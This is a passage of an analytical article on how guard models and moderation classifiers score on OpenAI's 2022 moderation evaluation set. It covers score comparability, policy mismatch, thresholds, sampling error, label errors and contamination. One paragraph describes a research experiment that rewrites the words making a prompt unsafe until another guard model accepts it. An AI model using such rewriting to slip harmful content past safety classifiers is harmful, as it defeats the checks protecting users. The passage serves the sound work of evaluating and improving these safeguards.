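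LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1 across six datasets but came fourth on OpenAI's, with 0.751. Llama Guard 3 had the best F1 on OpenAI's dataset, at 0.791, and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had the best AUPRC, at 0.887. Both models are from 2024. Newer models did no better, including Llama Guard 4 (F1 of 0.737) and Qwen3Guard (F1 below 0.69 at every size).

Lek and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, the smallest ShieldGemma model had an F1 of 0.162, while flagging every text would have given 0.47, so the model must have missed most of the unsafe texts. The threshold cannot fully explain the poor result, because the model's AUPRC, which does not depend on a threshold, was also low at 0.613. Google had reported 0.887 for the same model.

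In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models that accept images or audio as well as text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, had the highest F1 on OpenAI's texts, at 0.88. The best dedicated guard model scored 0.85, the same as the general-purpose MiMo-V2.5. Additional safety training raised the F1 of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B from 0.62 to 0.80 but lowered that of the much larger Qwen3-Omni-30B from 0.84 to 0.79.

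These scores are not strictly comparable with the others because Wang and colleagues list 39% of the dataset as unsafe, which would be about 655 texts instead of 522. They had language models relabel some of the sources in their benchmark, and may have done so here. With 39% unsafe, flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.56, so the untrained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B does only slightly better at 0.62. That model also misjudged 62% of the harmless questions in another part of the benchmark, which suggests that it was flagging almost indiscriminately.

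Mozilla has measured guard models with a single test program for its any-guardrail software library. Its documentation pages *gpt-oss-safeguard* and *WildGuard* give F1 scores of 0.825 and 0.816 on OpenAI's set. The gpt-oss-safeguard score is very close to OpenAI's own figure, but the WildGuard score is almost 0.1 higher than the other published scores for that model. Mozilla does not state how many texts it used. It may have tested a smaller sample, because its two scores equal 33/40 and 40/49, and such simple fractions would be unusual with all 1,680 texts.

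Mozilla's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if they use the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test program. Few of the scores below meet that standard unless they come from the same source. All are, or appear to be, for the merged verdict.

| System | Reported by | Date | AUPRC | F1 | Threshold for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Inan and colleagues | Dec 2023 | 0.787 | – | – |
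| OpenAI Moderation API | Inan and colleagues | Dec 2023 | 0.856 | – | – |
| Llama Guard, with examples | Inan and colleagues | Dec 2023 | 0.872 | – | – |
| ShieldGemma 9B | *ShieldGemma* | 2024 | 0.907 | 0.821 | Best on the test set |
| WildGuard | *ShieldGemma* | 2024 | – | 0.721 | Model's own verdict |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | OpenAI | Oct 2025 | – | 0.829 | Not stated |
| gpt-5-thinking | OpenAI | Oct 2025 | – | 0.798 | Not stated |
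| ShieldGemma 9B | Lek and colleagues | 2026 | 0.887 | 0.789 | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Lek and colleagues | 2026 | 0.873 | 0.791 | 0.5 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | Lek and colleagues | 2026 | 0.857 | 0.751 | 0.5 |
| WildGuard | Lek and colleagues | 2026 | 0.852 | 0.726 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wang and colleagues | 2026 | – | 0.88 | Model's own verdict |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Mozilla | Undated | – | 0.825 | Model's own verdict |
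| WildGuard | Mozilla | Undated | – | 0.816 | Model's own verdict |
| No skill (522 of 1,680 unsafe) | Calculated above | – | 0.31 | 0.47 | Flags everything |

### Other uses of the texts

Some published figures on the dataset measure how safely a chatbot replies to the texts, rather than how well a system classifies them. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing the safety of language models, sends the texts to a chatbot as prompts and passes the replies to OpenAI's moderation service. The chatbot's score is the share of replies that the service does not flag, and OpenAI's labels are not used. Even a chatbot that replied harmfully to all 522 unsafe texts would score 0.69 if it replied harmlessly to the 1,158 safe ones.

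Lek and colleagues also experimented with rewriting the texts. They used guard models to find the words that made a prompt unsafe, replaced those words and checked whether another guard model accepted the result. When they chose the words by the models' attention, a measure of which words influence the output, at least 77% of the rewrites succeeded on XSTest, compared with no more than about 15% on OpenAI's set. XSTest consists of short prompts that test for excessive caution. A likely reason for the difference is that the harm in OpenAI's texts is spread over whole passages, so changing a few words leaves most of it in place.

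## What a score on the dataset does and does not show

A score on the evaluation set measures how closely a system agrees with the labels OpenAI gave 1,680 texts in 2022. Most people who look up the score want to know whether a guard model will work in their own product, under their own rules, which the score does not measure.

### Policy mismatch

The best evidence on how much the rules matter comes from Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the Qwen team at Alibaba. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models that classify content as safe, unsafe or controversial. Content is controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or if different applications would classify it differently. To find such content in the training data, the team trained pairs of models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, used each pair to label texts it had not seen, and marked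 a text as controversial when the two labels differed.

Users can then run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts them as safe. The Qwen team tested both modes on OpenAI's dataset and on several others, including Aegis, which NVIDIA labelled under its own taxonomy, and the test set that accompanies WildGuard. These are the F1 scores:

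| Model | OpenAI's set | Aegis | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.688 | 0.914 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 0.813 | 0.760 | 0.856 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.721 | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 0.741 | 0.903 | 0.881 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.795 | 0.715 | 0.764 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.821 | 0.703 | 0.542 |

Switching the largest Qwen3Guard model from strict to loose mode raises its F1 by 12.5 points on OpenAI's set and lowers it by 15.4 on Aegis. The two smaller models show the same pattern. WildGuard, which has only two verdicts, fits Aegis well but flags too much on OpenAI's set, and the Qwen team concludes that OpenAI's labels follow a more permissive policy. The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the "controversial" label, which scored 0.702 on OpenAI's set and 0.861 on Aegis. The version with the label scored 0.802 and 0.909, using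 the better mode for each dataset.

The written policies show part of the difference. Qwen3Guard's violence category includes depictions of violence, and its sexual content category includes any sexual reference to individuals. OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy permits neutral depictions of violence and non-erotic sexual material.

A model that applies its own policy perfectly can therefore get a low score. If a model flagged all 522 unsafe texts, and also flagged 473 of the 1,158 safe ones because they were news reports or sexual references that its policy forbids, its F1 would be 0.688, the same as Qwen3Guard's in strict mode. A model that followed OpenAI's rules and raised no false alarms, but missed a third of the unsafe texts, would score 0.80.

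In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the labelling rules by keeping the texts fixed and changing the labels. They took 2,000 texts from five datasets, including 497 from OpenAI's, and had annotators grade each for severity on a five-step scale from benign to extreme. Under strict labels, which treat everything above benign as unsafe, Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 0.826 in strict mode and 0.580 in loose mode. Under loose labels, which treat only the top two grades as unsafe, strict mode fell to 0.548 and loose mode rose to 0.667. Strict mode's fall is partly due to the share of unsafe texts dropping from 50% to 25%, since F1 tends to drop with it. But loose mode's score rose despite that drop, so the reversal must come from the rules. Ding and colleagues also ran the model on OpenAI's original labels and got 0.685 in strict mode and 0.810 in loose mode, almost exactly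 the Qwen team's figures.

Strict mode scores much better when a test has no borderline content. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) uses 1,100 clearly harmful and 300 clearly benign inputs, with some of the harmful ones taken from existing datasets, including OpenAI's. Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode caught 94.9% of the harmful inputs and flagged none of the benign ones. Benign inputs this clear are easy to classify correctly, but the result suggests that most of strict mode's false alarms on OpenAI's set are on borderline texts, where the policies differ.

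Evaluators usually address policy mismatch by putting the dataset's own policy in the model's prompt. This helped Llama Guard, and the ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard teams also gave their models policies to match the test. But this works only for models that can take a policy as input at run time, and OpenAI has not published the full instructions its annotators used. The two short versions it published in 2022 conflict on violence, so they don't settle some of the labels, even for a model that follows instructions perfectly.

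For someone choosing a guard model, whether the model tends to flag too much or too little matters more than its F1. A children's education service might well prefer the model that scores 0.688 in strict mode, because the service would want to block many of the texts that the dataset counts as false alarms.

### Web text and chatbot traffic

Papers on guard models usually list OpenAI's dataset among their tests of prompts, the messages that users send to a chatbot, but most of its texts are from the web. *ShieldGemma* lists the dataset under prompt classification in its results, even though Google's team scored the texts as chatbot replies.

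The distinction matters because people write differently to a chatbot. They ask questions and give instructions, and a harmful request can be worded politely. For *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 real queries to the chatbot Vicuna and labelled 7.1% of them as toxic. One toxic query was for "the best version of Walter whites recipe". It contains no offensive word, so a classifier can recognise the harm only by connecting the name to the television character who makes methamphetamine.

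At its default settings, OpenAI's moderation service caught only 11.7% of the toxic queries in ToxicChat, though 84.3% of the queries it flagged were toxic. In Google's comparison, the service's best F1 was 0.790 on OpenAI's dataset and 0.254 on ToxicChat. This gap could reflect the kind of text, but ToxicChat also defines toxicity differently and has far fewer positives.

The same service can score higher or lower on chatbot queries than on OpenAI's set. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) reports that its AUPRC was 0.870 on OpenAI's set, 0.631 on real chatbot queries from ToxicChat, and 0.976 on real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large archive of chatbot conversations. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two chatbot collections to ambiguity, since the service gave 71.5% of the toxic LMSYS queries a score above 0.5, but only 14.9% of those in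 ToxicChat. A developer who knows only the 0.870 cannot tell whether the service's AUPRC on their own traffic would be closer to 0.631 or 0.976.

Two training experiments also suggest that results on public text transfer poorly. Lin and colleagues trained a small language model on six older datasets, separately and then combined. Its best F1 on ToxicChat was 0.516, compared with 0.721 after training on ToxicChat itself.

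Markov and colleagues found the same problem with OpenAI's own traffic, where AUPRC for self-harm rose about tenfold once they added synthetic and production examples to the public training data. Production texts were usually much longer than public ones and contained few-shot prompts, in which a user gives the model several worked examples before the request. The classifier also learned false cues from the public data. It gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were short tweets.

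These experiments varied the training data, so they are indirect evidence about the evaluation set, which is used for testing. But if training on public text prepares a classifier so badly for production text, a good score on public text is weak evidence that the classifier will do well in production.

Even if a system's error rates stayed the same, it would have lower precision in production than on the evaluation set, because violations are much rarer there. A model with precision and recall of 0.83 on the evaluation set catches about 433 of the 522 unsafe texts and wrongly flags about 89 of the 1,158 safe ones, or 7.7%. In OpenAI's random sample of production text, 3.4% was undesired. Among 100,000 such texts, the model would catch about 2,800 of the 3,400 violations and wrongly flag about 7,400 of the 96,600 safe texts. Its precision would fall from 83% to about 28%.

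### Harms the dataset leaves out

OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy has no category for illicit advice or for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety rules. Waibl and colleagues use 11 categories, including four that the 2022 taxonomy doesn't cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and violations of privacy. They chose the weapons, cyberattack and manipulation categories to match systemic risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

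A model can therefore score well on OpenAI's set and still be poor at detecting dangerous requests. ShieldGemma 9B has the highest F1 on OpenAI's set in the table above and the lowest on WildGuardTest, which includes jailbreaks. The Qwen team also lists it at 0.606 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where WildGuard scored 0.989. The contrast is slightly exaggerated, because ShieldGemma's 0.821 on OpenAI's set matches the figure Google obtained by tuning the threshold on the test set.

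The dataset also has no conversations, so it cannot test whether a model judges a chatbot's reply correctly in light of the user's request. Results on prompts are a poor substitute for results on replies. Qwen3Guard 8B's two modes differ by up to 15.4 points on English prompt datasets but by no more than 6.3 on English reply datasets. The Qwen team suggests that dataset policies diverge more on prompts because some allow borderline requests, on the assumption that the chatbot will answer them safely, while others block them before the chatbot answers.

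Some recent papers overstate what the dataset contains. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, list misinformation among the harms it covers, but none of its eight categories concerns misinformation. Ding and colleagues wrongly say it contains millions of samples. Neither mistake affects the scores in these papers, but a reader misled by the first could wrongly conclude that a guard model had passed a test for misinformation.

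### Sampling error and thresholds

With 522 unsafe texts, a measured recall of 83% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points:

1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 522) ≈ 0.032

The true figure could plausibly be between 80% and 86%. The margin is wider for single categories because they have fewer positives. With 50, it would be about 10 points. The formula also requires the texts to be a random sample of the content that interests the reader, and OpenAI has not documented how it selected them. The uncertainty about performance outside the dataset is therefore larger.

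Two models tested on the same texts can be compared more precisely. Waibl and colleagues use McNemar's test, which considers only the texts on which two systems disagree. Suppose one model catches 433 of the 522 unsafe texts and another catches 423, giving recalls of 83% and 81%. If they disagree on 12 of these texts and the first model is right on 11, chance is unlikely to explain its lead. If they disagree on 100 and split them 55 to 45, chance could easily explain it. The recall figures are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the models' verdicts on individual texts to tell the cases apart, and papers on guard models seldom publish those verdicts.

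Choosing a threshold on the test data, as Google did for ShieldGemma, biases the score in the model's favour. OpenAI released the dataset as a single file with no validation split, so a team that wants to tune a threshold fairly has to set aside some of the texts or use other data.

Picking the better of two modes has a similar effect. The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 0.900 for Qwen3Guard 8B over seven English prompt datasets, ahead of PolyGuard's 0.870, but it used whichever mode scored higher on each dataset. The published scores average 0.862 in strict mode and 0.863 in loose mode, both slightly below PolyGuard's average. A customer who knows which policy to enforce can legitimately choose a mode, but choosing the better mode for each dataset makes the comparison unfair to models that have only one.

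Other details of the set-up can affect a score far more, as Lek and colleagues' low score for the smallest ShieldGemma model suggested. Sai and colleagues list an even lower F1 for that model on OpenAI's dataset, 0.139, while Google reported 0.812. The model scored below 0.14 on all five prompt datasets in Sai and colleagues' comparison, which suggests a problem with the prompt format or threshold rather than with OpenAI's texts.

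F1 also doesn't show how systems behave when false alarms have to be very rare. Hu and colleagues measured recall on OpenAI's set at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which allows one false alarm among the 1,158 safe texts. Llama Guard caught 14.6% of the unsafe texts and OpenAI's service caught 15.1%. At a false-positive rate of 10%, they caught 75.9% and 82.4%. A service that handles millions of harmless messages a day may need a rate much closer to 0.1% than to 10%.

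The dataset is too small to measure detectors well at very low false-alarm rates. Hu and colleagues' detector measures how likely a chatbot is to begin its reply with particular words, such as "Sorry". One version caught 25.9% of the unsafe texts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 18.0% at a rate of 0.01%, which allows no false alarms on this dataset. A single safe text accounts for the whole difference, so if OpenAI labelled that text wrongly, the 18.0% figure is wrong.

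### Label errors, contamination and identity bias

Markov and colleagues give no error rate for the labels in the evaluation set. If only 5% of the labels in each class were wrong, a system that judged every text correctly would appear to miss 26 violations and raise 58 false alarms, and its F1 would be 0.92. Differences between systems that score close to that level would be weak evidence of which is better.

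Ding and colleagues graded 497 of the texts again, and comparing their grades with OpenAI's labels is one way to look for errors. A language model proposed a label for each text, two annotators checked it, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The comparison would not give an error rate directly, because the two teams used different rules, but it would identify texts that deserve a second look, such as any that OpenAI marked safe and the new annotators graded extreme.

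Contamination, the presence of test data in a model's training data, is a risk for any dataset that has been public for four years. The texts in this dataset are more likely than the labels to be in a model's training data, since many of them come from Common Crawl, a standard source for training language models. Training on the texts alone helps a model little on this test, but training on OpenAI's labels for them could let it reproduce the answers.

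Some developers disclose enough to check whether they used the dataset's labels directly. Sai and colleagues trained their guard model on a compilation of four other datasets. Ding and colleagues used two other datasets and removed any training query that exactly matched a text in their benchmark, although exact matching misses copies with small changes. The Qwen team describes its 1.19 million training samples as a mixture of human-annotated and synthetic data, which is too general to show whether the labels were used. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

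The score also barely reflects identity bias of the kind OpenAI found in its own early classifiers. Suppose the dataset has 20 safe texts that mention gay people neutrally, and a model with precision and recall of 0.83 goes from flagging none of them to flagging all of them, with no other change. Its F1 falls by less than 2 points, which a reader could easily mistake for noise.

An audit would need to break down errors by group, but the released file does not record which groups each text mentions. Hu and colleagues say they did not check whether their detector works equally well across demographic groups. Google's *ShieldGemma* team tried to reduce unequal treatment of groups by swapping identity terms in its training examples while keeping the labels the same, but warns that changing the group may still change the verdict. Swapping identity terms in the safe texts in OpenAI's set would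 test this directly, because a fair model's verdict on a neutral sentence should not depend on which group the sentence names.
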